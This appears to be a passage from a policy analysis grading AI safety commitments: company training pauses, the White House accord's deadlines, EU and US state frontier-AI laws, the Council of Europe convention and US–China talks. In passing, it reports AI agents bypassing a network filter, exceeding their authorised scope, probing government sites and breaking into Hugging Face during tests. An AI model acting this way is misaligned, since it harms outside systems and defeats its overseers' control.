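| September: OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot |
| September: OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

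Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The account of the filter comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

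Whether a pause meets the signalling condition depends on who would bear the harm it prevents. Suppose a pause costs a company 10 and removes a 20 per cent chance of a breach. If the breach would cost the company 80 in lawsuits and lost customers, the pause saves it 16 on average, so any sensible company would pause. If the breach would cost the company 20 and outsiders 200, the pause saves the company 4 on average, so only a company that counts the harm to outsiders would pause.

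The pauses of August and September look closer to the first case, because an agent that breaks into another firm's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits and regulatory action. Responsible Care likewise did more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution. The pauses are good evidence that companies respond to dangers that would cost them money, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to dangers whose victims could never sue, such as a pandemic started with a model's help.

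GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of the four cases. OpenAI reportedly gave up a planned flagship release because of its own tests, before the model had harmed anyone. However, customers don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and the decision came days after OpenAI had disclosed another incident, so a mixed grade seems right.

Outsiders also could not check most of the pauses. Training runs take place in private data centres, and a company can stop one project while moving its staff and chips to another. A pause would be more convincing if it began because a model had crossed a threshold written down beforehand, with no incident in the news, and lasted until an outside evaluator agreed that it could end.

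### The argument from competition

Companies reply that they can't hold back while others don't. Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its policy that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

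The argument that an AI company would increase risk by stopping alone can be correct, but only if the company is much safer than its rivals and they would speed up in response. Every company has a motive to believe both. Suppose one careful developer adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe and three careless ones add 1 point each, for a total of 3.4. If the careful one stops and the others speed up to win its customers, raising their risk to 1.2 points each, the total rises to 3.6. If they don't speed up, it falls to 3.0. If the company that stopped was as careless as the rest, the total falls from 4.0 to 3.6 even if the others speed up.

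Anthropic's record counts partly against the strong form of the argument. The company reports that it introduced the ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. A unilateral promise can apparently lead rivals to make similar ones when the protections cost little. Anthropic expects this to fail at the more expensive safety levels, which no company has tried yet.

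Other companies have written the same exception into their pledges. OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can free all the others to weaken their safeguards.

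Unlike the generations Gardiner describes, these companies exist at the same time and can bargain. Each could promise to hold back for as long as the others do, and a company gives up little by making this promise if its rivals refuse. These promises work only if each company can see what the others are doing, so competition is as good a reason to accept inspectors as it is to make limits conditional. A company that cites competition to justify conditional limits but resists inspectors weakens its own case.

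### The accord's first deadlines

The White House accord could supply part of that inspection. Each signatory promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. They also said that they would do this whether or not the law required it, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

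On 3 December 2026 officials and the six companies agreed on dates, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place.
- By the same day, each "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review its compliance.

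The accord gets a clear grade on timing because its deadlines are so close, an improvement on the original page. But they are also easy to meet. To hire an auditor by December 31, a company needs to sign a contract, which it can do without changing how it trains a model.

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the audit reform there. The six companies could easily copy that reform by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. A government task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its deadline is 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last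 deadline, so the task force could ask who chose each auditor and whether the public will see the findings.

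## AI laws and agreements between governments

A company can change its own safety framework at a board meeting, but it cannot change a law without the legislature. By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had laws covering the most capable AI models. In passing such a law, a legislature promises the public that it will restrain the companies. The indicators for timing, cost and reviews therefore apply to the legislature, while those for targets and verification apply to the duties the law places on companies.

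### Four laws on the most capable models

No single number measures how dangerous a model is, so all four laws use the number of calculations in its training as a rough substitute. The EU's AI Act requires every maker of a general-purpose model to take steps such as documenting it for regulators and publishing a summary of its training material, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. Makers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ calculations, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and a company that doesn't sign it must comply in some other way.

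California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and apply most duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a few models exceed that threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The three laws also apply to developers elsewhere if people in those states can use their models.

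| Law | Who checks | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No routine checker; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
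| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside auditor hired by the developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits from January 2028 |

California's *SB 53* was the model for the other two states' laws. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain safety incidents. According to a California Legislature analysis, developers can be fined for failures that include not following their own frameworks.

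That provision turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still writes the standard. The state can fine a company that promises to stop training at a stated level and then carries on, but it can enforce very little if the company only promised to "consider" stopping. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its firm promise to pause, though it gave other reasons and the timing alone doesn't prove that the law was the cause.

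Third-party audits were the hardest requirement to pass. California's earlier proposals included them, but lawmakers left them out of SB 53, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York also dropped them, but kept a rule that developers report incidents within 72 hours. This fits the theory that parties resist verification more than making promises. A more charitable explanation is that few people had experience auditing AI developers.

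Illinois was the first state to require audits of AI developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, because it makes companies disclose what they do and leaves the public to judge whether that is good enough. An auditor would check whether a developer followed its own framework, even if the framework was weak.

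The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform there. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send that copy to the attorney general. The developer has to keep the full report, so a suspicious investigator could presumably ask for it.

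### What a breach costs

The next table compares the largest fines with yearly revenue, for a company at the states' threshold and for one a hundred times bigger.

| Largest fine | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in any of the three states) | 0.2% | 0.002%, or about 10 minutes of revenue |
| $3 million (repeat violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.6% | 0.006%, or about half an hour |
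| 3% of turnover (EU) | 3% | 3%, or about 11 days |

Suppose following the rules would delay the larger company's next model by a month and cost it $200 million. A state fine of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion would deter it if the chance of being caught and fined in full were above about 13 per cent. If the Commission usually imposed only a tenth of the maximum, the EU fine would not deter the company either.

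New York's legislature passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then agreed to cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original $30 million penalty would have been 0.06 per cent of the larger company's revenue.

A state could count several violations in one case, and a proven lie in a published safety report could bring other lawsuits or frighten customers. But the Illinois law gives the public no right to sue under it and excuses misleading statements made in good faith, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

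The European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is a stronger tool than a fine. If the larger company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe and all of that depended on the model, each month off the market would cost it about $830 million.

### How the EU has used its powers

The Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. By then it could demand access to models and evaluate them before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A separate EU facility for evaluating advanced models is expected to open only in 2027, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026).

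The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

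In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside systems during tests, including the break-in at Hugging Face. By mid-month it had found no breach and imposed no sanction, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for the matter, said the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that learns of incidents from the press is unlikely to detect those that nobody reports,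 however large a fine it can impose.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree, and a court may have to decide. Even under the official's interpretation, the Act applies only after a model escapes. The Illinois law is better designed here because it requires a developer's framework to also cover risks from models the developer uses internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

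Questions are a normal first step, and four months is a short time for a regulator. The questions become a warning sign if the answers call for a test, an order or a fine and the Commission never proceeds to one. The EU's deficit rules are an example of how this can happen.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as diagnosing disease or supporting a criminal investigation. These were due to start in August 2026 for most such uses, and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. In July 2026 the EU's "omnibus" law postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

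When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it said that companies lacked the tools to comply. The technical standards that would turn broad duties into testable requirements were late, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would supervise compliance. A hospital supplier told to make its software "accurate" needs to know how accurate it must be and how to prove it. If the supplier guesses wrong, it may have to pay to redo the work.

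Critics replied that the delay left people without protection when software rejected them for jobs or loans, and that it rewarded companies that had not prepared. More than forty large European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Regnier said at the time that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later.

Under the Act's transitional rules, most high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of exempt systems, and some of the lost protection may never be recovered.

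The delay does not fit the usual pattern of backloading, because both new dates fall within the terms of the current Commission and Parliament, which serve until 2029. Outsiders can check the reason for the delay, since anyone can see whether a standard exists. If the risk of cancellation is 5 per cent a year, waiting 16 months lowers the chance that the duties ever start by less than 7 per cent.

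The EU has not protected the new dates against another postponement. The Commission's proposal would have started the duties soon after it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. The adopted law has only the fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but don't settle what happens if the standards are late again. Experts from the regulated industries help write those standards, so some companies that benefit from delay can influence the pace of the work. The EU could have removed that advantage by having the Commission issue temporary requirements whenever a standard missed its deadline.

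The high-risk rules get a mixed grade on the first indicator because the delay had a good reason but came with no safeguard against another. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the duties start on time, the critics' suspicion will look too strong. A second delay for the same reason would justify a warning.

The omnibus relaxed some rules, but it also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Breaches carry fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum fine for a company that mismanages the systemic risks of its most capable model.

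### Grades for the laws

| Law | Burdens on successors | Vague or easy targets | Verification and enforcement | Promises that cost nothing | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Clear | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| California SB 53 | Clear | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Warning |
| New York RAISE Act | Clear | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Clear | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Warning |

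Most of each law's duties take effect within about two years of adoption. Congress could still override the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Anyone can check whether a company has met targets such as publishing a framework or filing a report on time, but it is harder to judge whether it has adequately reduced a systemic risk. It is also unclear how much these laws change what companies do, because several leading developers had published frameworks before any of the laws required one.

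The EU has the strongest powers to verify compliance but has not yet publicly completed a case. The three states score better than company pledges because an attorney general who suspects a breach can go to court and demand documents. California does not appear to have fined anyone in its law's first eleven months. All four would score higher if officials tested models regularly and the states' fines grew with revenue.

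Legislators gave up something by passing these laws, since large companies lobbied against parts of them. But European politicians were mostly regulating American firms, and the American states passed versions that several of those firms could accept. The grade for what legislators gave up is still not a warning, because regulators and prosecutors can now enforce the laws against companies.

**Reviews.** New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It could tighten developers' duties without their consent, though no deadline obliges it to. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold unless the Parliament or the member governments object. California's yearly review only makes recommendations to the legislature about definitions,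 and the existing duty continues if nobody acts. In Illinois, developers review their own frameworks.

Two of the mixed grades may change within a year or two, when New York writes its rules and the EU decides what to do with the companies' answers.

### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. Its parties must make sure AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed.

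The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and was still not in force two years later. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). That article presents the view of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments express support and gain a reputation for protecting rights without having to change their laws.

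A signature has some legal effect, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. Ratification can be slow because ministries have to check existing law and parliaments have to vote. Portfolio mentions that some governments may also delay ratification because they are not eager for the monitoring it would bring. Once in force, the convention would set up a conference of its parties to interpret the text and monitor what governments do.

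The convention gets a warning on all five indicators:

- Nothing has fallen due, and the Biden administration, which signed for the United States, left office four months later.
- Parties may "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a party with suitable laws can comply by keeping them. The EU, the only one to ratify, already had the AI Act.
- The planned conference could not impose penalties, and governments would report on themselves.
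- An insincere government could sign as cheaply as a sincere one.
- An amendment would take effect only after every party had accepted it.

Most of the AI convention's warning signs come from its lack of definite duties, so they count as one piece of evidence. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer had the same score as the AI convention in 1985, and a protocol with real limits followed 30 months later. But the governments at Vienna set a date for negotiating a protocol. The AI convention has no comparable date and had not taken effect 27 months after it opened for signature.

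### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have the most to agree about, because companies in the two countries make most of the leading models. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

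ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese one uses "AI" and "in November". Neither defines an incident or sets a deadline for governments to report one.

Several things followed in November:

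- The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
- On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.
- Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
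- Bessent then said that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.

The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a result in the days that followed.

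The dialogue gets a clear grade on timing, because the first meetings were due within weeks, and warnings on the other four indicators. Governments can hold meetings without restricting any AI system. A government that did not disclose an incident could say that it did not qualify, and neither side can inspect the other's laboratories. The announcements do not oblige either government to do more if the talks go badly.

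These warnings matter less for the incident channel than for the rest. If an American company's agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that it was an accident. Neither country would gain much by staying silent, so the channel could work without inspectors, much as the agreed radio frequency for ships' distress calls does. It would work less well if the agent came from a secret military project.

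The understanding about military decisions lacks this advantage, because a commander who lets software choose targets may react faster than an enemy who waits for a human, and an outsider could not easily tell. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would also have to decide whether a person must confirm each strike or can approve a whole operation at once. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The new understanding is wider, but the governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance with either agreement.

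In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. That would be the first part of the dialogue to place requirements on developers.

### What a Montreal Protocol for AI would contain

The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, let members tighten the rules by a vote that bound even those who opposed the change, and gave money to poorer members. None of these AI agreements has any of these provisions.

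Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a version of the trade limits in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries, rather than companies, that regulate AI to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell them specialised AI chips. A small country that wanted to host careless developers would lose customers and equipment.

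Chips are the most promising thing to control, for some of the same reasons that CFCs were. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a town. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that fears human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty based on tracking chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could store occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later check whether the owner had exceeded a limit. No government yet requires chips to do this.

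The United States already limits chip sales to China because of the two countries' rivalry, but it has not offered to lift the limits in return for safety rules. A Montreal-style clause would make access to chips a benefit of joining the agreement. That benefit may lose value over time. Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of the best American chips they are allowed to buy because they were building their own, though he thought they were many years behind.

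The adjustment rule would need more changes. Under the 1987 ozone treaty, a majority could tighten the limits only if it accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. If votes under an AI treaty were weighted by computing power and the United States had 70 per cent of it, nothing could pass without American consent, while China could be outvoted. China would not join on those terms. If both had a veto, most disputes would end in the default outcome, so in a strong treaty the limit would tighten on a fixed schedule unless an independent panel found this unnecessary.

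The ozone fund paid factories in poorer countries to change their equipment. Few poorer countries train frontier models, so under an AI agreement they would instead be compensated for refusing to host companies that were avoiding the rules. They would want benefits such as access to tested models and to computing power for their hospitals and universities.

The comparison breaks down in three places.

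**Measurability.** A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone in 2027 as it did in 1987, but a given amount of training computation produces more capable models each year because developers find better methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need an eighth as many in two years, so a limit fixed at today's level would no longer cover it. A trained model is also a file that anyone who has it can copy, and no network of monitoring stations can detect the copies.

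Du Pont could sell substitutes for CFCs that cooled refrigerators just as well and made it more money. With AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. Companies can sell narrower or better-guarded systems, but customers may prefer a rival's unrestricted one.

**Military value.** Armies used halons, which the ozone treaty restricted, to put out fires in tanks, and negotiators could handle this with exemptions. Governments expect AI to affect who wins a war. Bessent has said that agreement on military safeguards won't stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. A country that cheated on a strict AI treaty might gain a decisive weapon, whereas cheating on the ozone treaty gained a country cheap foam. To meet the deterrence condition, an AI treaty would therefore need a far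 higher chance of detection or a far larger penalty. Both were close to zero under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program after joining it.

AI is easier to govern than climate change because only a few companies matter and many of the harms people fear would come within current leaders' lifetimes, and perhaps their terms of office. Even leaders who cared only about themselves would therefore have a reason to act.

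Negotiators could also begin with a duty that is easier to check, as they did when they required tankers to fit separate ballast tanks. China and the United States could each require companies to test a model for dangerous biological abilities before publishing it for download. Either government could download the other's models and repeat the tests without sending an inspector into a data centre. Neither army would lose much, because a published model is available to its enemies too. Such an agreement could score well on verification, but it would not cover models that companies or armies keep private, including those that escaped during tests in 2026.
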